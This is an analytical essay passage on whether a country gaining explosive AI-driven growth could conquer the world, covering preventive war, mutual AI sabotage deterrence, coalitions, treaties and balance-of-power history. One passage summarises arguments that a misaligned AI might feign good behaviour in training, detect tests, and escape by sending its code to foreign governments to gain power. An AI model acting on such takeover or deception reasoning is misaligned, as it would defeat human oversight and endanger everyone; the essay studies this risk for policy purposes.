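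The leading country could also use threats and bases without occupying whole countries. Kennan recommended something like this in 1948. He thought American policy should "maintain this position of disparity" in wealth without endangering the country's security, and that American thinking about Asia was far too ambitious. He wanted to keep Japan and the Philippines in hands the United States could control or rely on, and to withdraw from commitments in China. In the Middle East he advised against taking over British bases, because Britain would let American forces use them in a war anyway. The United States gained military access to much of the world this way at a small fraction of the cost of conquering it.

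A third possibility is to leave other governments in place but forbid them to build dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use a lead in superintelligence to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to gain that lead without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm the country and overthrow its government with tolerable losses, so the plan could require the conquest it was meant to avoid.

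Such a ban would also be hard to keep narrow. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspectors who began by monitoring a few large data centres would then need access to ordinary computers everywhere, and enough force to punish anyone who refused. Such an inspectorate would be close to what Assadi means by a world government, even if it used its power only to enforce the ban.

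Countries might also unite by agreement. Assadi describes most wars as failures of bargaining. If two countries agree about who would probably win, both can do better by avoiding the destruction and settling on terms that reflect the odds. A huge lead would make the odds obvious, but the weaker side would have to disarm first and trust the stronger one afterwards. Hoffman imagines two AI agents solving this problem by merging their goals. If the weaker one had 30% of their combined resources, the stronger might change its own goals to permanently devote up to 30% to the weaker one's goals. Governments can't rewrite their goals like this, but they might be able to build such terms into the AI systems that ran a joint administration.

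A settlement accepted under threat of defeat would still be world conquest as defined here, though far less destructive than a war. A voluntary settlement would have to begin before any country was strong enough to dictate terms. One proposal is an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues note that it faces some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States was the only country with the bomb.

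### Why it might conquer anyway

A government could attempt conquest out of fear, even if it had no wish for an empire. If its lead would last only months, and it expected its rival to use force against it after catching up, it would have a reason to act first. A government confident of staying ahead for decades could wait and negotiate. A short lead might therefore make a government more inclined to attempt conquest, even though it would be less able to succeed.

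Ideology is another possible motive. Assadi lists movements that wanted a world state founded on their own creed, including medieval Christian, early Muslim and Marxist-Leninist ones. He also warns against assuming that future conquerors will have familiar aims. Someone asking in the year 600 which state might come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Democracies could have ideological reasons too. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and a government that shared this fear might see conquest as the lesser evil.

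A small group might also take control of the leading country. Ordinary people did much to restrain the United States after 1945. In January 1946, for example, thousands of American soldiers in Manila demonstrated to be sent home. A group whose robots fought its wars and ran its economy would not have to worry about demonstrations, elections or taxpayers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power within the United States.

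Capture by a small group would change a democracy's behaviour more than the other motives would, because the public could no longer obstruct a conquest. A dictatorship is already under such control, so no coup would be needed there.

### Who would hold the advantage

The leading country's government might not control the technology that gave the country its lead. Private companies have developed most of the best AI so far. Forethought describes how one of them might gain a monopoly by being the first to automate AI research, then buying up most of the world's AI chips, sabotaging its competitors, and making the government too dependent on its services to interfere. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals, because it has a single management.

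However, the government would have strong security reasons to intervene, since the company could easily turn its industrial strength into military strength. The police and the army could reach the company's offices, data centres and factories. Until the company had forces of its own, it could keep its advantage only if the government cooperated or failed to act. A company that overcame this obstacle would in effect have captured the state.

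AI systems might also end up with the advantage. Assadi mentions this only in a footnote, but Rendall and colleagues make it central to their argument against an AI race. They accept that a state with superintelligence might replace the anarchy among countries with a hierarchy, but add that an AI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system with the wrong goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. Some current models can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

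Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so such an AI system would have a reason to seize it, and would not have to stay loyal to the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The leading country's advantage could then pass to a much weaker state, or to the AI using that state.

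Rendall and colleagues do not claim any of this is certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, so most put the chance below even. The risk would depend partly on how the leading country used its lead. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down and make its AI safe. A government trying to conquer the world before its lead ended would not have time to slow down, and it would be giving its least tested AI systems control of its weapons.

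## What rivals could do before the lead becomes decisive

Early in a growth singularity, the leader could not yet conquer a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Its rivals could bargain with it, threaten it or attack it, but they would know that their position was getting worse. The leader could promise to treat them well once it was stronger, but they would have little reason to believe that promise.

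### Why a promise may not prevent war

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which James Fearon analysed in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A settlement may suit both sides better than fighting, but a country that is growing stronger can demand better terms later, and nothing forces it to keep the old ones. The rival may therefore fight before the balance shifts, even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

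Suppose a rising country and its declining rival disagree about how to divide something worth 1. If they fight now, the rival has an even chance of winning all of it and the war costs each side 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 to the rival. A year from now the rising country will be much stronger, and war will be worth only 0.2 to the rival. After that, the rising country will have no reason to offer more than 0.2. The most it can do to keep the peace is to give up everything for the year before the shift. If the rival values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total concession followed by 0.2 is worth, as an average over all the years:

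(1 − 0.9) × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

War now is worth 0.4 to the rival, so it prefers to fight. But a lasting equal split would give each side 0.5, more than either can expect from war.

A slower shift would allow a peaceful bargain. If the rising country could give up everything for three years before the balance changed, peace would be worth about 0.42 to the rival, slightly more than war. With only six months, it would be worth 0.24. A growth singularity could make the commitment problem much worse simply by leaving less time for concessions.

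The risk of nuclear war can reverse the result. In the one-year example, peace is worth 0.12 less to the rival than war. If the rival's losses in a nuclear war would be three times the value of everything in dispute, a 4% risk that the war turned nuclear would be enough to make peace the better choice. But a rival that expected to get nothing after the shift would still choose war at any risk below 10%. Nuclear weapons therefore make it much less attractive to start a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later, but they are a less reliable deterrent against a government that expects to lose everything anyway.

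In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney suggests a way to make the leader's promise binding. The United States could write a rule against overthrowing foreign governments into its AI systems, and have those systems block any attempt to build AI without the rule. He doubts that the United States would agree to this constraint. China would also need a way to check that the rule was there.

### The record of preventive war

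The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power fears a deep decline. Germany before 1914 is one of his main cases. Its leaders expected the growth of Russia's army and railways to make German war plans unworkable within a few years, and in December 1912 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

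Fear of decline is a common motive in great wars, but decline does not usually lead to one, and many rising powers have escaped attack. Britain did not fight the United States when the American economy overtook its own in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the Americans had the bomb.

American officials came closer to a preventive attack in the early 1960s, when China was building its first nuclear weapon. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would barely change the balance of power, since American forces would remain far superior. He also thought that an attack might miss some sites and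 that China could rebuild the rest within a few years. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

The United States therefore held back even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. But those reasons for restraint would be weaker in a growth singularity, because a rival's explosive growth could change the balance of power far more than China's first bomb did, and a delay of a few years could decide which country came out ahead.

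Governments have bombed nuclear programmes since then. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those three target countries had nuclear weapons, whereas the two countries most likely to lead a growth singularity have large nuclear arsenals.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect nuclear powers to deter a rival's bid for dominance without going to war, by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A threatened state would begin with covert disruption and, if the leader refused to stop, move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

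Sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the leader had its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, when a lead of a few months might become overwhelming.

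The threat works only if rivals can see the bid in time, disrupt it badly enough to matter, and keep the conflict from getting out of control, and critics question all three conditions.

#### Seeing the bid in time

AI progress consists of many small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a leader could advance one step at a time without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. It might also hide some of its data centres. David Abecassis makes similar points in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He notes that even AI developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies would find it harder still. And if fully automated research led to a decisive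 advantage within days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, such research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

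That example shows that vague threats can deter attacks on a power grid, but every government already regards such attacks as hostile, whereas building a data centre is an ordinary commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn what superintelligence could do. They also want rivals to agree to inspections, to make the threat more precise. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

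Rivals could miss an early lead in software. Later stages would be easier to see, because a country that was doubling its number of power stations and robot factories every year could not hide them from satellites. But by the time the factories appeared, the leader might already have better cyberweapons and better defences.

#### Whether delay is enough

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr first made this criticism with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. The number of targets would also grow quickly. If a country had 200 important sites and doubled that number every year, it would have 1,600 after three years.

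Cyberattacks may do only limited damage too. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the ones it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries' progress but did not stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are now very vulnerable. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on research.

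Sabotage might prevent a decisive advantage if it only delays the leader by about as long as the follower is behind. If Chinese AI is about three months behind American AI, a three-month delay could erase the gap, unless the American response slowed China equally. A longer delay would put China ahead and give the United States the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. Slower progress on both sides, the outcome in Abecassis's war games, might therefore be enough to keep two growth singularities close together. It would not help countries too weak to sabotage either one.

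Sabotage might delay the leader, but the threat of it may not deter the leader from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a government that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. A government that races at least has some chance of success. The threat of sabotage will therefore deter the leader only if racing has some further cost, such as the expense of protecting its data centres, or if stopping brings some benefit, such as a matching halt by the rival.

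Although Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined leader might race anyway, they argue that the threat would still slow it down, push it towards less dangerous methods, and reveal its intentions if it refused every demand. This is a reasonable argument for making threats, but it implies that MAIM is a way to delay dominance and gain information, and that it offers less stability than its name suggests.

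#### Keeping the conflict limited

The leader could in turn deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took this possibility seriously, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

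Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn, in a passage Mazarr quotes, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watches the other's research so anxiously that it may attack because of a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation would reduce the dangers, since each step gives the other side a chance to back down. This argument is more persuasive when the steps can take months. If another week of progress might make the leader invulnerable, its rivals would be tempted to skip the milder steps.

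Delaney later put rough probabilities on the whole argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American progress by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, the threat would probably fail to stop the leader even though each step is more likely than not.

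### Who would attack, and when

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine a more drastic possibility, preventive war, in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They analyse three scenarios and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely when a country is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent someone else from getting one.

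A leader would have a better chance of winning such a war, because it could use the technology that its rival was still trying to build. It might also expect to lose its advantage within months. The follower might then be the country most at risk of a preventive attack, even though most of the debate about MAIM assumes that the follower would attack.

A later version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four things that affect the risk: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well different preventive measures would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and give whoever develops it first a decisive, lasting military advantage. Nearly the same beliefs would lead them to expect a growth singularity to end in conquest, so a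 government would become more dangerous as it took that possibility more seriously.

Rendall and colleagues think governments are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's best AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also lead to war. Secret cyberattacks could make each side overconfident, because a country might start fighting without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems.

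Jacob Stokes's CNAS report asks the American government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The attacker in his proposal would be the country that currently has the better AI, which is the pattern Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

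*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a country might tolerate its adversary's project if it believed it could win the race. Near-simultaneous growth singularities could therefore reduce the danger of preventive war, as long as both governments knew how close they were. A government that mistakenly thought it was falling far behind might still attack.

### Making an attack pointless

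Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make its own AI infrastructure and society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so he thinks no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and compares it to the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

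If both countries spread out and protect their data centres, neither gains much by attacking first, but if only the leader does so, its rival can no longer stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that this could make protecting AI projects against sabotage look like a drastic escalation. A rival might even attack before the work is finished.

Mazarr's plan suits a slow transition best. It would make war less likely if the leader never became strong enough to conquer anyone. In a fast growth singularity, a promise not to attack would let the leader pull ahead undisturbed, and the follower would have only the leader's goodwill to protect it afterwards.

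### Coalitions and embargoes

The other countries could combine against the leader. If the leader were the United States, they would start with about three-quarters of world output but only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If their output did not grow, an American economy that doubled every year would match it after 19 months, and one that doubled every month would match it in about seven weeks.

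A coalition would also have to stay together. Each member would prefer the others to bear the burden of opposing the leader. The leader could also offer cheap AI and favourable treatment to any country that stayed out. Small countries might prefer that offer to joining a coalition dominated by another great power.

An embargo could take effect faster than rivals could build a new army. If the leader's computing power would otherwise double in a year, half of the chips it would have by then have not been made yet. Countries that make essential chips or chipmaking machines could withhold them. This would give the Netherlands and Taiwan unusual influence, but both depend on the United States for security and might not be willing to use that influence against an American lead. Even under an embargo, better software could increase what the leader gets from the chips it already has.

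Embargoes can also cause the war they are meant to prevent. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply in reserve. Its leaders decided they had to fight soon or give up their conquests in China, and they attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. An embargo on a country in a growth singularity could give its government the same reason to attack before its advantage disappeared.

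### Agreements that keep the lead small

An agreement has a better chance of lasting if it prevents the shift in power than if it relies on the leader's generosity afterwards. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prevented such a shift by limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors each, so neither could build a shield that would let it attack without fear of retaliation. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

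Katzke and Futerman think that governments could agree on similar limits for superintelligence because they face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it expects the other to hold back too. For example, suppose each side's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races. A government then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. If the payoff for racing alone were 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do.

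Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint above racing while rivals hold back, because even the winner of a race would risk war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation could become possible when a model of the race includes shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI. A government that wanted to dominate and thought these dangers were small would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

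Limits must also be verifiable. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This seems doubtful for a growth singularity, which requires AI and robots to work throughout the economy. Abecassis would set the limits much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could see both more easily than they could judge what an AI system could do. However, such early limits would delay many of the benefits of AI, including much of the growth.

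The limits would have to leave other countries time to respond to cheating. If a country needed a year after breaking the limits to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors took two months to notice, the others would have ten months to resume their own projects or intervene. If the country needed only six weeks, it would have a decisive lead before inspectors noticed.

A shared project would prevent a lead by giving several countries the same AI at the same time. Its members could make seizing the project less attractive by dividing the computers among their territories. If two members each hosted half, either could seize its own half but would lose access to the rest. The members would still have to prevent secret national projects, so a shared project would need much the same inspections as a ban.

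### How much time each response needs

Past decisions and negotiations give a rough idea of how long such responses take. The last two columns show how much the leader's economy would grow in the meantime if it doubled every year or every month.

| Precedent | Time taken | Growth if doubling every year | Growth if doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 2.5% | 35% |
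| Assembling the coalition against Iraq, 1990–91 | 5½ months | 1.4-fold | 45-fold |
| American deliberation over China's bomb, 1963–64 | 14 months | 2.2-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 30 months | 5.7-fold | A billionfold, far past any ceiling on Earth |

AI might help governments negotiate and inspect faster, but they would still have to persuade legislatures, allies and generals. With a doubling time of a year, rivals could plausibly form a coalition or impose an embargo after the acceleration began, and might just have time for a treaty. With a doubling time of a month, only threats, sabotage and attack would be fast enough, unless the countries had already agreed on limits and had inspectors in place.

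## Whether several fast-growing powers would stay in balance

If two or more countries go through growth singularities at the same time, none can conquer the world without first overcoming the others. According to one of the best-known theories in international relations, they will prevent such a conquest by allying against whichever of them becomes strongest.

### The theory and its record

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that when a country threatens to dominate other states, they form alliances against it and build up their own strength, often by copying its weapons and institutions. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) quotes his remark that international politics "abhors unbalanced power" as nature abhors a vacuum. Waltz thought this pattern held throughout known history.

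His evidence came mostly from Europe, where coalitions defeated would-be conquerors such as Napoleon and Hitler. Scholars had devised the theory to explain Europe, so European evidence could not show whether it held anywhere else. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it on other parts of the world. The book's eight case studies include Assyria, ancient India, China before its unification and the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome. The contributors asked whether one state came to dominate and whether the others had tried to stop it.

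In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate. The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years and finds that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. Europe was unusual in never having a single dominant power for long. However, complete conquest was rarer than imbalance. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as unbalanced when one state dominates most of it, which can mean controlling its neighbours' foreign policy without ruling them.

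China is the clearest example of complete conquest. The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the farthest away, gave the others little help and fell last. China split into three kingdoms in the third century CE and broke up again later, so the Oxford University Press article is wrong to say that it never returned to a struggle between several states.

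Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why balancing fails. Each state would like the others to do the work, and some hate a neighbour more than they fear a stronger state far away. It may be unclear which state is the greatest threat. The strongest state can also buy off members of a coalition with a share of the spoils. Some of these problems would be smaller with only two or three great powers, since two powers have nobody else to leave the work to. But the European balance was repeatedly rescued by newcomers from the edge of the system, such as Russia and the United States, and a worldwide system has no outside powers that could do the same.

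Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances within Europe with those in the global maritime system over the past five centuries. Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe but much rarer at sea. When naval power became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers mainly wanted access to markets and were less interested in taking other great powers' territory. Their earlier study, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reported that even on land, coalitions formed only against powers that came close to dominating Europe.

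These habits could be dangerous in a growth singularity. States that wait until a country is close to dominance may have years to respond when economies double every thirty years, but only weeks when they double every month. A leading country that sold AI abroad and demanded no territory might also look like a harmless sea power. Unlike Victorian Britain, a country with automated factories could turn commercial dominance into military dominance before its customers reacted.

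In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes from four books on the subject that the strong versions of balance-of-power theory are untenable. He thinks a weaker version might be tenable without the assumption that attempts to balance produce a balance. Under that version, fast-growing powers would probably try to restrain the strongest, but they could fail.

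### Small differences that grow quickly

An alliance gains less from extra members when growth is hyperbolic. If three equally large powers are on the same growth path and one is three months ahead, the leader's output is 1 + L/s times each follower's, where L is its lead and s is the time left before its singularity. The leader therefore matches the two followers' combined output when it has three months left. With four followers, it would do so with one month left. Doubling the number of followers delays that point by only two months, unless a growth ceiling stops the leader first.

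The followers would do better to merge their economies. In Davidson's equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Two followers that shared all their technology and traded freely, while shutting the leader out, would pull ahead of it if their combined output was still larger than the leader's when they began. Together they would then be the strongest power and a danger to the former leader.

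Countries with equal output may also be unequally prepared for war. Hoffman points out that an AI agent specialising in conflict might seize the resources of a much stronger one that had put little into defence. All the agents would be better off if they only traded, but the first to prepare for war would gain an advantage. Similarly, if two countries had equal economies and each spent 3% of output on its military, one that raised its share to 50% would outspend the other by about seventeen to one until the other noticed and did the same.

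### Weapons that favour the attacker

Countries with equal forces may still be unsafe if attacking is easier than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They expected AI and robotics to affect it much as extra investment would, by increasing the number of weapons that countries can deploy and the number of software flaws they can find.

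In their model of an invasion, the defender does not know where the attacker will strike and spreads its force D evenly over N points along a border. The attacker needs B times the defender's strength to break through at a point, and at most M units can usefully fight there. At each point that the attacker hits with full strength, the force that gets through is:

M − B × D/N

If the result is zero or less, nobody gets through.

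Their cyberattack model has N undiscovered flaws in the defender's software. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then, on average:

A × (N − D)/N

The table shows what happens when both sides invest equally, with ten border points or ten flaws, B = 2 and M = 1.

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
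|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Extra investment helps the attacker at first, while there are gaps in the defence to exploit, but helps the defender once those gaps are filled. In the invasion model, a defender with five units is safe even from an attacker with five hundred, because only one unit can attack at each point and half a unit can stop it. A country might therefore be able to resist a far richer one once its defences reached a certain level.

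A defensive advantage requires weapons of similar quality and a fixed number of places to attack. A growth singularity could undermine both conditions. For example, an economy that wrote ten times as much software might have 100 flaws instead of ten. If the attacker and defender each independently found half of them, the attacker would have, on average, 25 flaws that the defender had missed, up from 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automation would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They argue that the conditions for a defensive advantage are unlikely to hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms.

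More investment might even weaken the defender's position. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model of cybersecurity in which the attacker's AI can erode the value of the defender's AI. The more the defender invests, the more value there is to erode, so an initial defensive advantage can shrink. The two cyber models make different assumptions, and neither shows which side would have the advantage in a real war between automated economies.

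Biology may favour attackers more clearly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a virus can spread while scientists are still looking for a cure. But a plague cannot hold territory, and it might reach the attacker's own people. Among several equal powers, such weapons would be more useful for deterring conquest than for carrying it out.

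Striking first can also matter more than having the larger force. Two countries might each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. If two warheads can destroy a silo, either country could destroy all of the other's missiles with 20 of its own. Equal forces would then make a crisis more dangerous, because each government would know that the other could win by attacking first. Submarines and mobile launchers make such an attack much harder.

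There is little evidence on how often an advantage for attackers has caused wars. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon complains that scholars have used the First World War both to form the theory that such an advantage causes war and to test it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a large one. With a moderate advantage, states need expensive armies to keep the peace, and their wars are large. A large advantage makes war likely but tends to make it quick and cheap. That may reduce the total damage, but quick, cheap wars also make world conquest practical.

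The growth ceiling might not remove the danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that when a technology approaches its limits, defenders can no longer rely on having better versions of it than attackers. Equal powers' safety from one another would then depend largely on whether the final technologies favoured attack or defence.

### If the advantage changes hands

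Two powers could be equal on average and still take turns being ahead. The United States might lead first because it has more computing power, and China might overtake it later because it builds factories faster. Each could have a decisive strategic advantage for a few months while it was ahead.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, argues that this situation could not last. The author finds it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage at different times without any of them using it to secure its control over the future. The instability would have to end in a single dominant power, an arrangement between several powers, or a catastrophe such as AI taking over. The essay gives these rough probabilities:

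| Goal of the leading project | Chance it pursues this goal | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | 2/3 | 1/4 | About 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe. If these guesses are right and there is no catastrophe, an outcome with several powers is 1.5 times as likely as one with a single ruler.

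The opposing view is that uncertainty would keep each power from attacking while it was ahead. No government can fully rehearse a disarming attack, and it might learn only years later, if ever, that it could have won. The American nuclear monopoly ended without an attack on the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues expect the balance of power in an AI race to be unusually uncertain, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

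Uncertainty about who would win can lead both sides to expect victory. A cautious government that thought it had a 70% chance of success would hold back, but a reckless one might attack. Fear of losing its lead would make a government more tempted to attack.

The risk of an attack also grows with each temporary advantage. If a power has a 10% chance of using each advantage to attack, the chance of at least one attack over ten advantages is 65%. If the chance is 1% each time, the total is about 10%. The essay is therefore right that frequent reversals would be hard to survive indefinitely, but a growth singularity might produce only a few before both countries reached the ceiling. Uncertainty could prevent conquest for that long, even if it could not do so permanently.

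### A coalition that wins and then divides

With three great powers, any two can combine against the third. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the system stable. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) summarises R. Harrison Wagner's argument that it does. If three powers are about equal and one seizes another's resources, the third cannot make up the difference. It should therefore help whichever power is under attack, and a would-be attacker who expects this will not attack.

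Motin argues that three-power systems are the most violent, because a power without an ally may face destruction. He tested this on the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE and on two periods when three states divided China. He concluded that war among the great powers was more common in such systems and that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. When one power suddenly declined, the other two rushed to take what they could. These three ancient cases are weak evidence about countries with nuclear weapons, because even a power fighting two others could now destroy cities in both.

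He illustrates the choice of allies with powers A, B and C, whose strengths are 9, 6 and 3. The winners of each war divide the loser's strength between them:

| War | Winners' strength afterwards |
|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | A has 11, B has 7 |
| A and C defeat B | A has 13, C has 5 |
| B and C defeat A | B has 12, C has 6 |

C does best by joining B, but B is then twice as strong as C. On a hyperbolic growth path, B would also reach its singularity in half the time C would need. C would be safer if the war ended before A collapsed, because A could still help C against B.

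This resembles the problem Davidson raised about winning trade blocs, whose members could keep splitting until one group controlled everything. The danger is greater after a war because the victors' armies are already mobilised and may be stationed on each other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union became rivals almost as soon as they had defeated Germany. They did not fight each other directly, partly because both were exhausted, and within a few years both had nuclear weapons.

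### Countries outside the balance

A balance among the leading powers does not protect weaker countries. No two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914, but they divided most of Africa in that period. Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco in 1904 in return for French acceptance of British control in Egypt, and in 1907 Britain and Russia divided much of Persia into zones of influence. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 without serious opposition from the other great powers.

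Dividing weaker countries can even help preserve a balance between great powers. Kaufman and colleagues describe a practice called compensation, in which a great power accepts another's gain because it makes a similar gain itself. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned all of Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795. If two countries in a growth singularity both needed more land for solar power, taking it from a third would be much safer for them than fighting each other.

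Rivalry between leading powers can protect a weaker country if each wants to stop the other from taking it. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave central Siam independent as a buffer between their colonies. Siam survived but lost outlying territory to both.

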